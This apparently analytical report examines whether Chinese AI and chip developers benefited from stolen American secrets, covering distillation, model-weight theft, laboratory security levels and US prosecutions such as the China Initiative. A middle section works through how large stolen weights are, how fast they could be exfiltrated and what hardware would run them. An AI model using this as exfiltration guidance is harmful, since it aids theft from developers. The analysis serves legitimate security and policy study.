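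The leading Chinese models are nearly all open-weight, so American companies can run this kind of comparison against their own unreleased weights, and they have a strong motive to publish a match. Anthropic has publicly accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distillation, but not of releasing Anthropic's own weights. But a careful thief would keep the stolen model private and publish only a new model trained on the stolen model's answers, which would look much like ordinary distillation.

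The LessWrong analysis found that open models lag further behind on private test questions than on public ones. A copied model would do as well as the original even on questions nobody has seen before, so this result does not fit the wholesale copying of American models, though it doesn't rule out stolen training methods.

Chinese companies' papers are weak evidence for or against theft. A company that received finished methods might describe them without the failed attempts that normally come first, whereas Moonshot and DeepSeek describe problems, partial fixes and later corrections. American researchers would also recognise one of their own secret tricks if it appeared in a paper. But a company could leave a stolen trick out, and a match would not prove theft, because two teams working on the same problem often find the same answer.

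Engineers can cut a chip open and photograph its layers. In 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights examined a bitcoin-mining chip made by SMIC and judged that its 7-nanometre process looked like a close copy of TSMC's. SMIC's co-chief executive at the time, Liang Mong-song, had been a senior research director at TSMC, so the similarity could come from his experience as well as from documents. The similarity and the photographs of Samsung's recipe are the kind of evidence one would expect if copying had played a real part in Chinese chip-making.

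Investigators have found signs of copying in chips and of distillation in models, but nobody has published comparable signs of stolen weights or training methods in a leading Chinese model. That absence is evidence against large-scale theft having built those models. It is much weaker evidence against the theft of a few well-chosen secrets, which could have saved a developer some months without leaving a trace.

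### When the thief takes the model itself

Model weights meet the five conditions differently than documents do. One theft is enough, since a single set of files contains the whole product. The recipient can run the model without understanding how the owner trained it. If the model is closed, there is no lawful way to get the same thing. The recipient also skips the training run, the step where China's chip shortage matters most.

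The size of the files follows from simple arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Developers often store weights at 16 bits each and can compress them to 8 or 4 bits, which usually lowers quality. Leading American companies keep their parameter counts secret, so the table uses Chinese models of known size.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
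| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 1.3 terabytes | 0.7 terabytes | 0.3 terabytes |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | 2 terabytes | 1 terabyte | 0.5 terabytes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 6 terabytes | 3 terabytes | 1.5 terabytes |

A thief could send three terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in less than seven hours. This is why some laboratories limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold their weights. At a limit of ten megabits per second, the same transfer would take four weeks, giving security staff much more time to notice it. Such a limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

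Running the stolen model would take fairly little hardware beyond the drive that stores it. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so three terabytes of weights need at least 22 chips. Three servers with eight chips each would hold the model and leave some memory for the text it is processing. At $25,000 to $50,000 per chip, the chips would cost roughly $600,000 to $1.2 million. The recipient would also need software that matches the model's design, which any leading Chinese laboratory could write. A laboratory could do a lot with a few hundred chips, though serving millions of customers would take many thousands.

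A stolen model might be most useful for training other models. The owner of a closed model can ban false accounts and hide the model's reasoning. Anthropic shortens or paraphrases some of what Claude writes between steps so that competitors learn less from it, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's account. Someone with the weights avoids these defences and can train another model on the full set of probabilities the stolen model assigns to each possible next word.

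Stealing a model that was already on sale would give only a brief advantage. A thief who took Claude Fable 5.1 on its release would have been only about two months ahead of what anyone could download, until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. For hacking skills, the lead from stealing Claude Mythos Preview would have lasted at least five months, until GLM-5.3 came out. Stealing a model that its developer never releases would give an even longer lead.

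Stolen weights also leave the recipient dependent on further theft for newer models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a stolen model, which is useful at once, with a stolen method, which a developer can apply to several generations of its own models. A country would prefer the weights if it wanted to hack its enemies this year, but might prefer the methods if it wanted to build the best models itself.

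Nobody has publicly reported that a leading American model's weights were stolen for China. Weights have leaked without espionage. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the files online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model online. Both leaks came from a wider circle of people than a company would let near its best model today. A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the owner might not know about it. As SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024, a skilled intruder can copy the weights and leave without changing the original.

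### How well laboratories protect their weights

The usual yardstick comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive was one of the authors. They also defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

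1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who spend modest effort on a target;
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
4. the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers;
5. those states' top-priority operations.

The last level is far above normal business security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for reaching it, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

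On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that this was well below what protection against China requires. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact level, since an outsider can't see most of a company's defences.

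However, Anthropic's own account leads to a similar conclusion. In 2025 Anthropic said its new security measures protected model weights against non-state attackers. In its August 2026 report, according to rud.is, it still did not claim protection against sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several unknown software flaws, and it said no leading AI developer could reliably stop them. The ten controls it lists include limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to the weights. The published version withholds caveats about six of the ten, so readers cannot tell which ones have weaknesses.

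Anthropic also expects the temptation to steal model weights to grow. Stricter customer checks and stronger defences against distillation make theft relatively more attractive, so they can push a determined competitor towards this worse route.

OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and divided its offices into areas with separate access, according to another Financial Times report, relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic has hired from American intelligence agencies for a team that watches for risks among its own staff. Before it listed its shares in November 2026, it told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more to try. As a listed company, it must now disclose a breach within four business days of judging it material, unless the government asks for a delay. This should make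 breaches harder to conceal, but only those that the company discovers.

Some specialists doubt that companies can manage this alone. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the government should treat the security of leading laboratories as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that the two highest levels might require government help.

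They also warn that strict security could slow American research. Weights can sit on a few guarded machines, but methods are in researchers' heads, messages and notebooks. To protect methods from a determined state, a company might have to move staff into isolated buildings, restrict their travel and stop most teams from learning what the others are doing. Researchers who can't talk to one another make slower progress. If such rules delayed an American laboratory by four months and prevented a theft that would have saved China three, China would end up closer than it would have been without them.

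## Whether prosecutions slow the transfer

A prosecution can slow the transfer by stopping the defendant, deterring other people, pushing companies to guard their secrets better, or cutting off the recipient. Nobody seems to have published measurements of any of these effects for AI, because nobody knows how many thefts would have happened without the prosecutions. The evidence comes from individual cases, and it is strongest for the first effect, stopping the defendant.

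### Stopping the defendant

Seizures and arrests have interrupted some transfers. FBI agents seized Linwei Ding's devices the day before his one-way flight to Beijing, and they arrested Xiaolang Zhang at the airport. But an arrest can come late, as it did for Chenguang Gong, who designed infrared sensors for detecting missile launches.

Gong moved more than 3,600 files from his Los Angeles-area employer to personal storage devices in the spring of 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Investigators later found some of the files at his temporary home. They also learned that he had been applying to Chinese talent programmes since about 2014, while working for several American technology companies. In one proposal he offered to produce electronic converters like those his employer made. A judge sentenced him to 46 months for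 the 2023 theft, but by then he had spent about eight years offering his skills, and possibly his employers' designs, to Chinese state programmes. Seizing a device also doesn't recover copies already sent elsewhere.

### Deterring other people

A thief's expected time in prison is the chance of conviction multiplied by the length of the sentence. Criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on ordinary crime suggests that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does.

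In AI cases, both the punishment and the chance of being caught seem low. Ding received a sentence of just under a year, and Google took about a year and a half to notice his uploads. For someone who reaches China, the chance of prison is close to zero. Weibao Wang flew to Guangzhou the night agents searched his home and reportedly found an executive job there. American prosecutions therefore mainly threaten engineers who want to stay in the United States or come back. They are less of a threat to engineers who plan to move to a Chinese employer for good, and those engineers are the most likely to deliver the technology. An indictment can still keep a fugitive from visiting countries that would extradite them.

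Even a coworker's arrest may not deter an engineer. Six months after agents arrested Zhang, a colleague reported seeing Jizhong Chen taking photographs inside the same Apple project, according to the charges against Chen. However, court records don't include engineers who considered copying files and decided not to risk it, so they can't show that deterrence fails.

### Effects on companies and recipients

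Other companies can learn from a public trial how a theft was carried out, for example that Ding got past Google's software by pasting material into his own notes. Trade-secret law also encourages good security, because it protects only owners who took reasonable measures to keep their information secret. But a trial can also expose the victim's mistakes. Ding's lawyers told the jury how many employees could open Google's documents, and a company that expects this may prefer to dismiss a suspected employee quietly. AI laboratories have tightened their security since Ding's arrest, but distillation and official warnings gave them other reasons to do so.

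Prosecutors have rarely acted in time to stop a recipient from using transferred technology. CXMT was mass-producing memory chips by 2023, three years before the Seoul High Court ruled that the company's former head of development had used Samsung's secrets in China. Fujian Jinhua lost its suppliers early, but because of export controls rather than prosecution, and a court later acquitted it.

### The China Initiative

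The largest American attempt to slow the transfer through prosecution was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 and ended in February 2022. According to the USC US-China Institute, the Attorney General's goals included prioritizing trade-secret cases and developing a strategy against "non-traditional collectors" in laboratories and universities.

Members of Congress complained in a letter led by Chu and Hirono (2025) that the department never formally explained how it decided which cases belonged to the Initiative. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review therefore built their own database from the department's announcements and, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*, extensive court records. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases against 148 people. Only 19 of the cases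 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and 40 people had pleaded guilty or been convicted.

Most of the defendants who were not convicted still faced charges, so that conviction rate of about a quarter does not measure how many were innocent. Of the 95 people with charges pending, 71 were in an unknown location or a country that would not extradite them. The rate is more useful as a sign of how often an American indictment ends without a trial.

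The department had a poor record in prosecuting academics. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) reported department statistics showing 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions in nearly three years. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by the advocacy group APA Justice, cites a wider Law360 count of 24 academics and government scientists, nine of whom had been acquitted or had their charges dismissed. APA Justice also found that the department had removed several failed cases from its online list without explanation.

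Most of the academic cases accused researchers of misleading their universities and funders, not of stealing secrets. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go on trial under the Initiative. Prosecutors said he had hidden from NASA that he held a post at a Chinese university. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021 because prosecutors had not shown that he intended to deceive the agency.

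Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a nanotechnology researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 for allegedly failing to disclose ties to China. A year later, prosecutors concluded that they could not prove the accusations, Thomas reported for the American Institute of Physics, and a judge dismissed every charge. By then Chen's laboratory had closed and his research group had broken up.

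Some convictions brought small penalties. AIP reports that a former Texas A&M professor agreed to a 13-month sentence that he had already served, and that a mathematician in Illinois received a year's probation for failing to report a Chinese bank account. Neither case suggests that much technology reached China.

The Initiative also covered serious thefts, including Xiaoqing Zheng's at General Electric. CSET's *DOJ’s China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* reports analyst Emily Weinstein's argument that the Justice Department should have separated espionage from research integrity. Few of the collapsed cases involved copied files, so they are weak evidence against prosecuting people who copy files.

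### Why it ended, and the attempts to revive it

Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced the end of the China Initiative on February 23, 2022, in the speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen 2022). He said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping cases under one country's name had fed a "harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He added that the loss of trust could itself harm security. The division would supervise academic cases more closely, weighing the evidence of intent, whether a false statement mattered, and any link to national or economic security. It would also consider civil or administrative remedies instead of charges.

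Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee have tried to revive the Justice Department's China Initiative. In September 2025 the committee voted 34–28 for a spending package, with an instruction in the accompanying report for the department to restore the programme's policies (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). Negotiators removed the instruction in January 2026, after 82 groups backed a letter opposing it. President Trump signed the bill on January 23.

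The dropped instruction may matter less than what investigators are doing. In June 2026 the defence lawyer Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told an online panel that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". *China Initiative 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that Fisher described a large increase in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. Fisher sees only people who hire lawyers, and they are not a representative sample, but official counts of indictments would leave out the pressure that investigations without charges put on researchers.

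### How scientists of Chinese descent responded

The best-known evidence of a cost comes from a paper that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. For an earlier version, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers;
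- 61% had thought about leaving the United States;
- 45% of those who had obtained federal grants now wished to avoid applying for them;
- 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

Among those who wanted to avoid grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, which was a reasonable fear given cases such as Hu's.

The sample was not random. The researchers ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, and frightened scientists were probably more willing to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this bias would exaggerate the Initiative's effect, as would respondents' wish to give answers that seemed acceptable. Prosecutors also dropped the charges against Chen while the survey was open, when attention was at its height. The percentages are better evidence that fear was common than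 of how common it was.

To count actual departures, rather than people thinking about leaving, the researchers looked for people with Chinese surnames who first published at an American institution and later gave an address abroad. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a Stanford summary of the published paper, reports 19,955 departures from 2010 to 2021. The annual number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. That implies the number moving there each year rose from about 430 to about 1,760.

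Departures were already rising before 2018, as Chinese universities offered more money and better laboratories. SCCEI puts the increase after the Initiative began at 75%. If that compares 2021 with 2018, departures grew by about 7% a year before the Initiative and 20% a year during it. The acceleration may partly reflect the Initiative, but the pandemic and a rise in anti-Asian hostility came in the same years, and 83% of the survey's respondents said they had experienced insults outside work. Without a comparison group that faced the same conditions but not the Initiative, its effect can't be isolated. More than 1,000 of the people who left in 2021 were life scientists, so the total is weak evidence about AI.

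### Studies with a comparison group

Later researchers compared American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues with those who had worked only with other foreigners. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied inquiries into foreign funding by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which began in 2018 and seldom led to criminal charges. In simplified form, their equation is

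Y_it = β(C_i × P_t) + a_i + y_t + e_it.

Y_it is the logarithm of scientist i's output in year t. C_i is 1 for scientists with earlier Chinese collaborators and 0 for others, and P_t is 1 from 2019 onwards and 0 before. The term a_i removes lasting differences between scientists, y_t removes changes that affected everyone in a given year, and e_it is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β is the extra change from 2019 onwards among scientists with Chinese ties.

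Biomedical papers by the 35,140 scientists with Chinese ties fell by only 2.1% relative to the comparison group of 78,086, but citations to their papers fell by 10.1%. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic. Jia and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese ties became more likely to leave the United States. The fields hit hardest then grew more slowly in both the United States and China. Someone whose only aim is to slow China might count that as a partial success, but it came from losing lawful collaboration and slowed US research too.

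More recent work covers fields closer to AI. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second, and the losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing.

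Many scientists changed topics, which reduced the loss of funding for some but not for those in sensitive fields such as digital hardware. Li and colleagues cite Gang Chen, who moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. If enforcement is meant to preserve an American lead in chips, losing such a researcher to another subject seems counterproductive.

The study measures the effect of all the tensions between the two countries, including visa rules and export controls, not just prosecutions. Also, a scientist who stops publishing may have joined an American AI company that keeps its research secret, which would be no loss to the United States.

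American computer science departments still employ many professors of Chinese descent. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078, about half of whom had started since 2018. The paper treats the shortage of longer-serving professors as a sign of damage, but a growing field would also have many recent recruits. The count includes only current professors, so it doesn't measure how many have left.

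### How fear can move knowledge

A researcher who moves to China lawfully brings years of tacit knowledge and can answer questions, train students and correct mistakes. If fear of prosecution persuades such a person to move, enforcement has caused a transfer of technology that theft could not have achieved.

Ding's employee had compared the two of them to Qian Xuesen, the rocket engineer whose case is the classic example. In 1950 American officials withdrew Qian's security clearance over alleged communist ties. They kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles. Their treatment of him delayed the transfer of his expertise but also gave him a strong reason to take it to China.

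The nearest case in AI, that of Song-Chun Zhu, is less clear. Zhu directed a centre for computer vision and learning at the University of California, Los Angeles, and announced in 2019 that he intended to return to China. He now heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article that spread on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump and the Initiative for sending scientists like him home. However, its author could not speak for Zhu's motives, and China was also offering generous support.

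Fear of prosecution can also keep guilty people in China. If Ding had acted on his remark about not daring to return, it would have been worse for American security, because he would have stayed near potential customers with his experience and his files.

Nobody has the numbers needed to judge how much this matters. If the Initiative drove away even a few leading AI researchers, that would outweigh a theft like Ding's, which nobody showed had helped a Chinese company, but it would take many more to outweigh a theft like CXMT's. Xie and colleagues themselves say that very few have returned compared with those who stay, and most of the leading Chinese AI researchers whom the Carnegie Endowment tracked were still in the United States in 2025.

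### The case for more enforcement

Supporters of the Initiative argue that the threat justified its focus. In a proposed instruction quoted by Chu and Hirono, the House committee called the Initiative's closure "deeply irresponsible" and cited Justice Department figures that 80% of economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60% of trade-secret cases had some link to China. These figures partly reflect where agents looked, but the convictions of Zheng and Yanjun Xu show that agents did find real cases.

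The Justice Department has consistently said that it charges people for what they do. John Demers, who ran the National Security Division when the Initiative began, said it was "very much focused on behavior" and pointed to defendants' varied ethnic backgrounds, Ambrose reported for the American Physical Society. Demers also said that hiding a funder was more than a paperwork offence, because readers need to know who paid for research. Olsen distinguished the Chinese government from people of Chinese descent when he closed the Initiative. At Ding's trial, prosecutor Casey Boome told jurors that "it is not a crime to want to help China succeed", The Wire China reports.

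Of the 148 defendants in MIT Technology Review's database, 130 were of Chinese heritage, which contradicts Demers on the mix of defendants. That alone does not prove bias, because Chinese talent programmes mainly recruit people of Chinese origin, so fair investigators would also find many of them among the offenders. A better test is whether cases against them fail more often. The law professor Andrew Kim examined Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015 and found that about a fifth of defendants with Asian names were never convicted of espionage or another serious offence, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. The sample was small, but the result suggests that prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against defendants with Asian names.

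Chu and Hirono reply that closing the Initiative did not hamper work against Chinese espionage. Prosecutors charged Ding and Gong afterwards, though two cases are too few to tell whether investigators missed others. Olsen's test of intent and harm would have allowed both prosecutions and probably stopped Hu's. It would give supporters most of the theft cases they want while causing less fear, provided that investigators apply it before they search someone's home.

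### Better security and civil suits

Unlike prosecutors, company security can stop a theft before the files leave. After the tip about Ding, Google's staff took only days to find hundreds of uploads, many with names that matched codenames for its AI chips. The same search during the first inquiry would have taken little effort.

Companies can also check recent downloads whenever an employee of any origin resigns. Peter Kim copied Broadcom's files in his last days there, and Gong transferred more than 1,800 files after accepting a job with a competitor. But a check at resignation would have come too late to stop Ding's early uploads, and no software would have detected the 12 pages that a Samsung engineer copied by hand. A company that watches only its Chinese employees would miss other thieves and recreate the fear that the Initiative caused.

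Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an American company can sue in federal court without waiting for prosecutors, and it need only show that its claims are more likely true than not. It can ask for an early order barring use of the disputed files, as xAI did when an engineer left for OpenAI. A weak civil case does less harm to defendants than a weak prosecution because it can't send them to prison, though it can still end their careers. The company pays for the suit and may have to reveal embarrassing details, and an engineer rarely has enough money to cover the company's loss.

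Civil suits can be more effective against companies. Motorola sued Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired its engineers in Malaysia and used its source code. A jury awarded Motorola about $765 million in 2020. Judges later reduced the sum, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that damages under the Act could cover Hytera's sales worldwide because part of the misuse took place in the United States. A suit can therefore threaten the profits of a company that sells abroad, but a Chinese AI developer that has no foreign assets and earns its money at home or gives its models away would have much less to lose.
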